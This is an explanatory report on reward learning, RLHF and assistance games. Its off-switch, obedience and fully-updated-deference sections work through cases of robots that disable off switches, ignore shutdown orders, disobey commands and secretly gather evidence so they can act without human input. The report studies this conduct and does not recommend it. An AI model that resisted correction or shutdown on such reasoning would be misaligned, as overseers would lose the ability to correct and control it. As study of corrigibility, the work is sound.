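# Whether a machine that has finished learning from human feedback has learned what its designers meant

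## What does it mean for a machine to learn a goal from people, and to finish?

Reward learning is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how machines can work out what people want from their behavior, such as how they perform a task, which of two results they pick, or when they step in to correct something. The machine estimates a goal from this evidence and acts on the estimate. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to turn raw language models into chat assistants. Older versions come from robotics. A more theoretical version, the assistance game, comes from researchers who worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal very competently.

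At some point the learning stops, or the machine treats it as done. After that, much depends on whether the machine learned what its designers meant and whether it still lets people overrule it.

### Rewards, policies and regret

Suppose a household robot carries coffee from the kitchen to the study, with a white rug in between. Crossing the rug takes one minute and going round it takes two. The owner dislikes waiting but dislikes coffee stains much more.

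A *reward function* is a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. Suppose the owner's wishes amount to 10 points for delivered coffee, minus 1 for each minute and minus 4 for crossing the rug. Crossing takes one minute and earns 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 points, while going round takes two minutes and earns 10 − 2 = 8. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses what to do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as giving each situation a set of probabilities over actions, so "always cross" and "toss a coin at the edge of the rug" are both policies. *Regret* is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy, so "always cross" has a regret of 8 − 5 = 3 points a trip.

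How well a robot appears to do depends on whose reward we use to measure it. If a programmer forgot about the rug and wrote down only the coffee and the minutes, crossing would score 9 against 8, and the robot would look perfect by that reward while still losing 3 points on every trip by the owner's. The *true reward* is the reward function that captures what people meant, and the *learned reward* is the machine's estimate of it.

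Designers usually forget something like the rug, which is the main reason they infer goals instead of writing them down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that nobody quite knows how to write a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but annoys the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. People are much better at recognising a good result than at specifying one in advance, so it makes sense to collect their reactions and have the machine infer the goal from them.

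### Two kinds of evidence

One kind of evidence is a demonstration. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy; *inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Early work assumed that the person always takes the best action, which is untenable, because a single slip by the demonstrator would then count as proof against the true reward. The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use for many sorts of feedback, the probability that a person picks option c when their reward function is r is

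P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ that was open to the person. The number β stands for how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the formula describes someone choosing at random, and as β grows it comes to describe someone who only ever picks a best option.

The coffee robot can use this formula to learn about the rug. Say it starts with two candidate rewards, one in which the owner minds the rug (the 4-point penalty) and one in which the owner does not (no penalty), and gives each a probability of one half. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. The robot then watches the owner carry a cup to the study, and the owner goes round. With β = 1, an owner who minds the rug would do this with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵), about 0.95. An owner who does not mind it would do so with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁹), about 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each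 prior probability by the matching figure and rescales so that the results add up to one:

P(minds | went round) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.78.

The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next observation. A second walk round the rug raises the probability to about 0.93, and after ten such walks the odds are roughly 300,000 to one. These figures depend on the assumption that the owner's route reveals how they feel about the rug. If the owner was only avoiding a cat that slept there all week, the robot would reach the same near-certainty. This is a small case of *misspecification*, an error in what the learner assumes.

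Comparisons are the other main kind of evidence. There are tasks that people can judge but cannot demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and nothing like a human body. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward they used the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952:

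P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the learned reward gives one result 2 points and another 1 point, the formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because only the difference matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and β = 1. It implies that people almost never err when the difference is large, which Christiano and colleagues corrected for by assuming that one answer in ten is random, however obvious the choice.

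With two candidate rewards, the full Bayesian sum can be done by hand. With a neural network that scores video or text, it is usually impractical, so designers use a single reward function, the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. They call such a network a *reward model*. By itself, it gives a score but no measure of how uncertain that score is. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks on different samples of the data and used their disagreement as a rough estimate of uncertainty, but using this estimate to choose questions made the results worse in some tasks.

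Other behaviour, such as switching a robot off, fits the same scheme. Jeon and colleagues observe that the person could have left the robot running, so the choice is evidence that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. The off-switch game, an argument that an uncertain machine has reason to leave its off switch alone, builds on this inference.

### Assistance games

A person who demonstrates a task in inverse reinforcement learning acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this a poor model of how anybody teaches, and put the person and the machine into one game instead. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL); most researchers now call it an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

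- a set of states, for instance where the cup, the robot and the owner are;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine, with a rule for how likely each next state is, given what both of them do;
- one reward function that both players share, containing a parameter θ which only the person knows (in the coffee example, how bad it is to cross the rug);
- a prior over starting states and values of θ, known to both players;
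- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

Because the payoff is shared, the machine does better by learning θ and the person does better by teaching it, although the rules require neither. The machine does not adopt the person's tastes. A robot that infers that its owner wants coffee should fetch some for the owner, not start wanting coffee itself.

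In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot works alone and can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The robot sees one of each, so its posterior is spread evenly from 1/3 to 2/3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once no more evidence can arrive, the best the robot can do is act as though θ were the average of its posterior. Here that average is 1/2, so the robot makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If θ was really 0.35, 90 staples would have been worth 58.5, so the robot's regret is 8.5 even though it made no mistake in its reasoning.

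A person who understands how the robot interprets the demonstration can prevent this. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each only when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. When θ is 0.35, the person makes two staples, which slightly exaggerates the preference, and the robot then makes 90 staples.

Such games are hard to solve, and for years researchers managed it only in toy settings with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people construct buildings in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first learning algorithms proven to be efficient for a version where the two players interact repeatedly. The guarantee is relative to about 63 percent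 (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of policies would have earned, and they proved that no practical algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF is a simpler method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI recipe that made it famous. The recipe starts with a language model already trained to imitate answers written by contractors. In the reward-model stage, contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings using the Bradley-Terry formula. In the policy stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version.

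People take part in an assistance game throughout, whereas in RLHF their part ends once they have given their judgments, and the policy is then trained as if the learned reward were the true one. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this gives the assistant no incentive to ask what a user meant, and that it rewards an answer that fools the rater as much as one that helps. Christiano and colleagues had described their own method as a special case of an assistance game in which the person's only move is to state a preference. That description fits the set-up, but the policy they trained does not weigh different possible values of θ against each other.

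In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on assistance games as a student recalls that the "much cruder" RLHF had nevertheless become the default by 2022, and thinks assistance games were just too hard to apply to large models. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. Lambert explains that this process also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

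### What was "meant", and what counts as "finished"

Nobody can observe a person's θ directly, so experimenters write a reward function themselves, hide it from the learner and call it the true reward. In the Minecraft game, this reward measures distance to a goal building, with a point gained for each correct block and lost for each wrong one. In some of their experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score in the underlying task. Using a known reward in place of a person's lets experimenters measure regret, but it also removes a good part of the difficulty, because a real client may change their mind about the roof, or have no view on it until it is built.

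With real users there is a further gap, because the contractors who judged the answers from OpenAI's models had not written most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could interpret a prompt differently from what the user intended. An experiment in which a learner "recovers the true reward" therefore shows that it can recover a reward the experimenters wrote, but not how well it can learn what people mean.

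"Finished" is ambiguous too, and each of its meanings raises a different version of the question in this report's title.

Finishing can mean that the posterior puts nearly all the probability on one reward. The coffee robot is in this position after ten walks round the rug. We then need to ask whether the favoured reward is the true one, and what reason the machine still has to accept correction when one more protest from the owner would hardly move the odds. Some learners never get this far. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that if two goals make exactly the same actions best, watching an ideally rational person who acts as if alone does not change the odds between them.

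It can also mean that the machine has met a stopping rule. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a robot stop asking for demonstrations once

P(regret ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α,

that is, once it is at least, say, 95 percent probable that the robot's policy loses no more than a tolerable amount. This can happen while the posterior is still wide. Whether the rug penalty is 4 points or 40, the robot should go round, so it has no need to find out which. Trinh and colleagues want the machine to make this judgment because people find it difficult to inspect a learned reward and tell whether it matches their intent. But the robot computes the probability from its own posterior, and the doubt is whether a machine with faulty assumptions can notice that it has not learned enough.

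For a language model, "finished" usually means that training has ended and the developer has frozen the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer may stop because a schedule or budget has run out, regardless of how much the model has learned. A user can still correct the model in conversation, but the weights don't change until the developer trains it again, perhaps on fresh comparisons. There may be no posterior to examine, so one has to ask whether the reward model gave high scores to the right behaviour, and whether the trained policy still behaves that way in situations that training never covered.

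## Why would a machine unsure of its goal accept correction, and why does this fade as it learns?

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If a robot sent to fetch coffee treats its reward function as settled, an owner reaching for the off switch is just an obstacle to getting the coffee.

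The remedy proposed in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) is to leave the machine unsure of what the person wants and have it treat the person's use of the switch as evidence. The machine would then have a reason of its own for *deference*, which means letting the person's decision override its own choice. The argument is short and mathematical, and most later disputes are about its assumptions.

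### Three moves and a switch

A robot is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- *act*: carry out the action at once, bypassing the person (disabling the off switch is one way to do this);
- *wait*: announce the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off;
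- *switch itself off*.

Both players receive the same payoff, as in every assistance game:

| Robot's move | If the person would switch it off | If the person would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Write p(U) for the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is then

Δ = E[p(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

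where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. The first term is what waiting earns. The other is what the robot earns by deciding alone, either by acting or by switching itself off, whichever is better. If Δ is positive the robot does best to wait, and if Δ is negative it does best not to.

Suppose first that the person is perfectly rational and allows the action exactly when U is zero or more. Waiting then earns U when U is positive and nothing otherwise. If the robot expects the action to be good on the whole, the only difference between waiting and acting is that waiting avoids the cases where U is negative, so Δ is the average harm that the person would prevent. If the robot expects the action to be bad, its alternative is to switch itself off, and Δ is the average benefit that it would miss by doing so. In symbols,

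Δ = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}.

Neither quantity can be below zero. The paper's main theorem is that, with a perfectly rational person, the robot's incentive to wait is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good still gains a little by waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The robot learns from the person's choice whether U is positive, but only because that choice depends on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time regardless of what the robot was about to do, waiting would yield half of E[U], which is never better than the best the robot could do alone.

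If the robot is already certain of U and the person is perfectly rational, Δ is exactly zero. The robot can predict the person's answer and loses nothing by waiting for it, so certainty by itself gives it no reason to get round the switch. If the person may err, Δ turns negative, because a robot that is certain can only regard a correction as a mistake. A corollary in the paper states that, for a robot that is certain, waiting is optimal if and only if the person is perfectly rational.

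When the incentive to defer is exactly zero, a small drawback is also enough to stop a robot from deferring. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that a robot that is certain of its goal never defers, even to somebody who never makes mistakes, if communicating with that person lowers its utility at all.

### How the incentive shrinks

Few robots would be wholly certain and no person is perfectly rational, so the cases in between matter in practice. Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean 1, so that acting at once is worth 1 on average. Early on, the standard deviation is 2, which puts the probability that the action is harmful at about 31 percent. Waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is worth 1.40, so Δ is 0.40. After more evidence, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation has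 fallen to 0.5. The probability of harm is now about 2 percent, and Δ is 0.004.

Now let the person make the wrong choice 5 percent of the time. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model human error in this way, as a probability of picking the worse of the two options. Write L for the average harm that a perfect answer would prevent, G for the average benefit that a wrong answer could block, and ε for the error rate. For a robot that expects the action to be good, the incentive becomes

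Δ = (1 − ε) · L − ε · G.

With the wide belief, L is 0.396 and G is 1.396. With the narrow one, L is 0.004 and G is 1.004.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Δ, person never errs | Δ, person errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.40 | +0.31 | 22% |
| 0.5 | +0.004 | −0.05 | 0.4% |

The robot with the narrow belief acts without asking only because it has learned more. The person is as reliable as before, and the action looks no better on average. At the start the robot would have waited for a person who was wrong one time in five, but now it will not wait for one who is wrong one time in a hundred.

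A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, because people err more often when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann-rational person instead and find the same pattern. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² · E[p′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here p′(U) is the slope of p, meaning how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as it gets better, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random. The other term is what it gains because they aren't random, and it has the variance of the robot's belief as a factor. As the robot learns, the variance and the gain both go to zero, but the loss from mistaken corrections remains.

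Sometimes this is the right result. In one of the paper's examples, an autonomous car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by programming it to treat all evidence as noisier than it is, which keeps it unsure, but beyond a certain point this makes the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a version of the game where the robot gets one noisy reading of U. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, and extra doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

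The opposite error, too little doubt, is easy to make by accident. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons and then chose whether to act, defer or do nothing. The robot sometimes deferred when it kept a probability distribution over the person's tastes, even an approximate one, but never when it kept only the single most probable estimate. This follows from the mathematics, because a robot that treats one estimate as certain expects to learn nothing from the person's answer. An ordinary reward model in RLHF is also a single estimate, so the off-switch argument gives no reason to expect a chatbot trained on one to defer. This doesn't show that the chatbot would resist being switched off, because it doesn't calculate Δ before it acts.

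### Obedience in a robot that learns from orders

In the off-switch game, the robot's belief is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) adds learning. In each round of its game, a person orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features (for the coffee robot, these might be minutes taken and stains made), and only the person knows the weights. The person is Boltzmann-rational, so some orders are mistakes. The robot uses every order as evidence about the weights. The simulations used ten actions and ten features, with new random feature values in each round.

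Milli and colleagues measured the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order. They proved that the ideal robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot in every round, and it can do better only by sometimes disobeying. After seeing a hundred orders, for example, it can average out the person's mistakes, while a robot that always obeys has to carry them out. In the simulations, obedience fell steadily as the robot learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one available. When the person was more erratic, this took longer and the robot eventually gained more.

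This is a good argument for some disobedience. A self-driving car going too fast in the snow should let its owner take over, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. However, a machine that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. It then follows an order only when it would have done the same thing without one, so the order has no effect on what it does. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

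The gain from disobedience also depends on the robot having the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues tested two ways of getting the model wrong. When the robot's list of features left out things the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had followed orders. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than necessary but eventually achieved the full gain from disobedience. They concluded that designers should err on the side of too many features.

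How the robot forms its estimate also matters. The ideal robot averages over its whole posterior. A simpler robot uses *maximum likelihood*, keeping only the single best-fitting estimate, as a reward model does. The simpler robot was safer in two respects. It follows the person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice, which the ideal robot may not do. Its actions also don't change if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is, whereas the ideal robot's can.

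That is consistent with the simulations in which a robot with a single estimate never deferred, because the two games differ in when the robot hears from the person. In the obedience game, the robot has already received the order, without giving anything up to get it, and fits its estimate to that order. In the off-switch game, the robot must decide whether to invite an answer at all.

Milli and colleagues also turned this early obedience into a test for missing features. A maximum-likelihood robot can nearly always find weights that explain one order taken alone. If it often can't, something is probably missing from its list. Imagine three actions with two features each, scoring (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No set of weights makes the middle one the single best choice, so a person who keeps ordering it must care about something else. The test runs as follows:

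1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are.
2. For each of these orders it fits weights to that order alone and checks whether it would then have chosen the same action.
3. If it would have done so nearly every time, it begins to act on its own estimate. Otherwise it goes on obeying.

A robot that ran this test did better than one that did not when its model was missing features, and just as well when nothing was missing. The test is attractive because the robot looks for evidence against its own model before relying on it, but it can catch only errors that make orders inexplicable. The coffee robot whose owner was avoiding a sleeping cat could explain every detour by a dislike of stains. The test also runs only once, so it would miss any concern that first came up in the eleventh order. Ryan Carey later constructed other cases in which errors in a machine's model make it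 stop deferring.

### One round and free answers

The theorem assumes that the game is played once and that asking carries no penalty. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes these assumptions to see whether the robot stays *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction or shutdown and does not try to prevent it.

In the first version, the game runs for 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes one of them and the person tells it to shut off. In a one-round game the robot would comply. Here it correctly concludes that the proposed action is bad, but 99 rounds remain in which the other action might turn out to be good. The robot therefore does best to ignore the instruction, sit out the round and propose the other action next time. Letting the person also answer "wait", meaning "not that, but stay on", fixes this. The robot can then infer from an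 instruction to shut off that neither action is worth staying on for, so it has no reason to refuse.

The repair relies on the person judging well, and plans that span many rounds are hard to judge. If people make more mistakes about longer plans, a robot that knows this will overrule them more often. Freedman and Gleave suggest having the robot ask about small steps instead, but this requires many more questions. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be useless, so once the burden of answering is taken into account, the best policy is to do some things without asking. They did find that most of the failures were mild. The robots typically paused or looked for more information, and they were unlikely to go ahead with what the person had rejected.

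A commenter on the essay by Freedman and Gleave objected that the danger comes from a robot with a wrong model of human error, rather than from the error itself. If the robot knew exactly how the person errs, ignoring some instructions would mostly serve the person well. That fits the worked example above. If the error rate really is 5 percent and the robot's narrow belief is accurate, acting without asking is better for the person on average. If the robot has narrowed its belief too far, it still calculates that it should act without asking, so nobody gets the chance to object.

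### What the person doesn't know

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot with perfect knowledge of the person's wishes could need an off switch, because the person might know some fact that the robot lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show that the theorem no longer holds when the robot knows something the person doesn't, even if the person is perfectly rational and the robot loses nothing by asking.

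In the main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
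| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A person on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so they refuse. A person on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, which averages +2, so they agree. Averaged over the four combinations, always asking earns (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code. The person answers as before, so the crash never happens, and the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest that any pair of policies can achieve. The assistant therefore serves the person best by sometimes acting without asking, even though the person makes no mistakes.

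Always asking becomes optimal again if the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen. But giving the person more information, short of that, can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three operating system versions, Garber and colleagues found that the assistant always asked when the person could see only the first digit of the version number. When the person could see the whole number, the best policy was for the assistant to ask about one type of code and run the other on its own, which raised the pair's payoff from 1 to 4/3.

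Private knowledge can also stop a robot from asking when it ought to. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, so the move would be worth −840 on average. The floor operator can't see this. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30 percent and the value of a safe retrieval at 430, so the move looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her, and she would let it go ahead if asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask and the load falls. The failure is starker because the model gives the robot no option of stopping by itself. The remedy is for the operator to treat the robot's question as a warning. Tong shows that she can learn to do this over repeated rounds, though her response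 comes one round after the question.

### Reasoning like a textbook

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the comparison with free information. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free information applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule (*conditionalisation*). An agent that follows a theory of rational choice that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can reasonably turn down free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would only approximate it. Neth argues that if a machine gives any probability to its own updating going wrong, there are situations in which maximising expected utility means refusing to learn.

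It is unclear how often such situations would come up. Neth also disputes the assumption that a person's answer reliably reveals what they prefer. This looks like the more pressing problem, because people mishear questions, tell polite lies and deceive themselves. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about its value to her is spread evenly from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong, Rob does better to book without asking.

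Rob still satisfies every condition of Good's theorem here. The theorem guarantees that it is worth *hearing* Alice's answer if Rob stays free to choose afterwards, but not that it is worth being *bound* by it. When Alice is never wrong, Rob would follow her answer even if he were free to ignore it. When she is wrong 2 percent of the time, he still loses nothing by listening, but he books the hotel whatever she answers.

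One reply is that Rob should overrule an answer that is probably a slip. Neth agrees, provided Rob's prior is sensible. But designers made machines uncertain about their goals because they could not specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior over reward functions is presumably no easier.

### Another way to find out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their game is also limited because the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

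In the worked example, with the wide belief and a person who errs 5 percent of the time, the robot earns 1.31 on average by waiting. If it could disable the switch and then find out U exactly, say from years of the person's messages, it would earn 1.40, which is 0.09 more. The robot's uncertainty makes the information valuable, but the argument doesn't require the information to come from the person.

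## Is it dangerous if a machine stops deferring once it has learned all it can?

The best-known objection to making machines safe by keeping them unsure of their goals rests on the possibility that a robot could learn what people want without leaving them able to switch it off. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from around 2017 on Arbital, a reference website on mathematics and AI safety, sets out this objection. It gives the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group. The article begins with a case in which uncertainty works as intended.

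### Three possible gardens

The original example has three candidate reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, but gives no numbers. Suppose a robot gardener thinks its owner wants vegetables (U₁), flowers (U₂) or a lawn (U₃), each with probability one third, and believes the owner knows which. If the robot plants the right garden, it is worth 100 points, and the wrong garden is worth nothing. The robot could also plant half flowers and half lawn, which would be worth 55 to an owner who wanted either. The owner, a slow and clumsy gardener, would plant the right kind of garden, but it would be worth only 60.

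The robot starts on vegetables and sees the owner heading for the off switch. It concludes that vegetables were wrong, which leaves flowers and lawn at one half each. Arbital lists five things the machine could do at this point:

| Option | If the owner wants flowers | If the owner wants a lawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry on with vegetables | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Switch to flowers | 100 | 0 | 50 |
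| 3. Switch to a lawn | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 4. Do what is best on average (half of each) | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 5. Shut down and leave the garden to the owner | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The robot does best to shut down. In general, it prefers this to acting on its current beliefs whenever

½ · U₂(u) + ½ · U₃(u) < ½ · U₂(v₂) + ½ · U₃(v₃),

where u is the result of option 4, v₂ is what an owner who wanted flowers would produce, and v₃ is what an owner who wanted a lawn would produce. The robot is much the better gardener, but the owner knows what to plant, and here that matters more.

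The case for shutting down gets stronger as the number of possible goals grows. With ten equally likely gardens and no useful compromise between them, a guess would be worth only 10 points on average, so even a very clumsy owner would do better. The case gets weaker if a good compromise exists. An example on Arbital is a machine that is unsure only whether to make paperclips or staples. It could fill half the universe with each, which by its own measure would probably be better than anything people would do.

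### The sixth option

The list is incomplete because the machine could also avoid being shut down, gather as much evidence as it can about which goal is right, and then pursue that goal.

Suppose the robot can find out what the owner wants by noticing which seed catalogues they read and which of the neighbours' gardens they stop to admire, but the delay loses 5 points. This sixth option is worth 95 whichever garden the owner wants, far more than shutting down. It would still be the better choice if watching gave the robot only a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly, because 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65. Once the robot has its answer, the owner has nothing left to tell it and would only do the gardening worse by taking over.

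This can become a problem before the robot finishes learning. It doesn't yet know whether the answer is flowers or a lawn, but it can already predict that it will find out and will do better than the owner in either case, so it has a reason to guard the switch today. Arbital makes the point more generally. If we can predict that a machine would want to run things without interference after seeing all the evidence, a sufficiently capable machine can predict this too. A Bayesian that can foresee its own conclusion should already act on it. Such a machine would be no easier to shut down than one with a fixed goal.

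This claim is about very capable machines. The sixth option isn't available to a robot that can learn only by asking its owner, and a robot that plays a single round has no reason to preserve itself for later rounds.

An owner who rushes to the switch thinks the machine's eventual conclusion will be wrong, not just its current guess. But the machine treats the rush as one more piece of evidence, updates on it, and again considers it best to act on its updated beliefs. We would need a machine that expected every conclusion it reached about its goal to be wrong, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Arbital compares this to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the fatal one. Arbital leaves open whether any theory of decision-making can produce such a machine.

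### Making the goal impossible to learn

The trouble comes from the machine's ability to learn. Arbital rejects the solution of building a machine that believes it can't learn any more, because this would undermine the machine's reasons for shutting down.

To accept shutdown, the gardener must believe that an owner who wants flowers will plant flowers and an owner who wants a lawn will sow grass. But then anyone watching the owner can tell which one the owner wants.

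Suppose instead that the robot expects the owner to do the same thing in either case, say plant half of each. Watching the owner would then teach the robot nothing. The mixed garden might still be good enough to be worth shutting down for, but the robot can plant the same garden better. It would get 55 points where the owner might get 45 by hand, so it carries on.

The last possibility is that the robot's uncertainty has no connection with human behaviour at all, and no observation could ever settle it. Leaving the garden to the owner then has no special advantage, because the owner's choice is no guide to the right one. Say the robot is stuck at 70 percent for flowers and 30 percent for a lawn. It will score every possible garden by

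U_Δ = 0.7 · U₂ + 0.3 · U₃.

Planting flowers everywhere scores 70, the mixed garden 55 and the lawn 30, so the robot plants flowers everywhere. A machine programmed with U_Δ as its one fixed goal would do the same. The robot still has a 30 percent doubt, but that doubt no longer affects how it treats its owner.

The forum essay *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the general point that a machine has a reason to be cautious only while it expects to learn more, though people tend to think that being unsure of its goal is enough. The essay cites a theorem that the amount an agent expects to learn from its own actions falls to zero over time.

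A machine can also stop learning because learning more isn't worth the trouble. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the off-switch paper's first author, pointed out that working out what they want takes people time and hard thought, and disturbs their peace of mind. The best solution to an assistance game may therefore leave some of the person's wishes undiscovered, even where the machine could have discovered them. The name "fully updated" is slightly misleading, because a machine can reach this state while still uncertain about much of what the person wants.

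### Was the true goal on the list?

In October 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explained the argument to general readers and included a short exchange about it between Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Yudkowsky. The blog's example is a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Such a machine has good reason to find out which colour that is, but this gives it no reason to let anyone turn it off.

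Russell thought this missed the point of the proposal. A machine could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a prior probability of zero. A sensible designer would start with a weak prior that ruled out very little, and the machine would converge gradually on what people want.

Suppose the robot gardener's owner actually wants the plot left as a wild meadow. The robot starts with a probability of 33 percent each for vegetables, flowers and a lawn, and 1 percent for the meadow, and it assumes that one in twenty of the owner's reactions is a mistake. It proposes the three gardens in turn, and the owner objects to each. The probability of the meadow rises to 16 percent, and after a second round of three objections it is 78 percent. But if the robot had started with a probability of zero for the meadow, that probability would stay at zero however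 many times the owner objected, and the robot could only infer that its owner makes a lot of mistakes.

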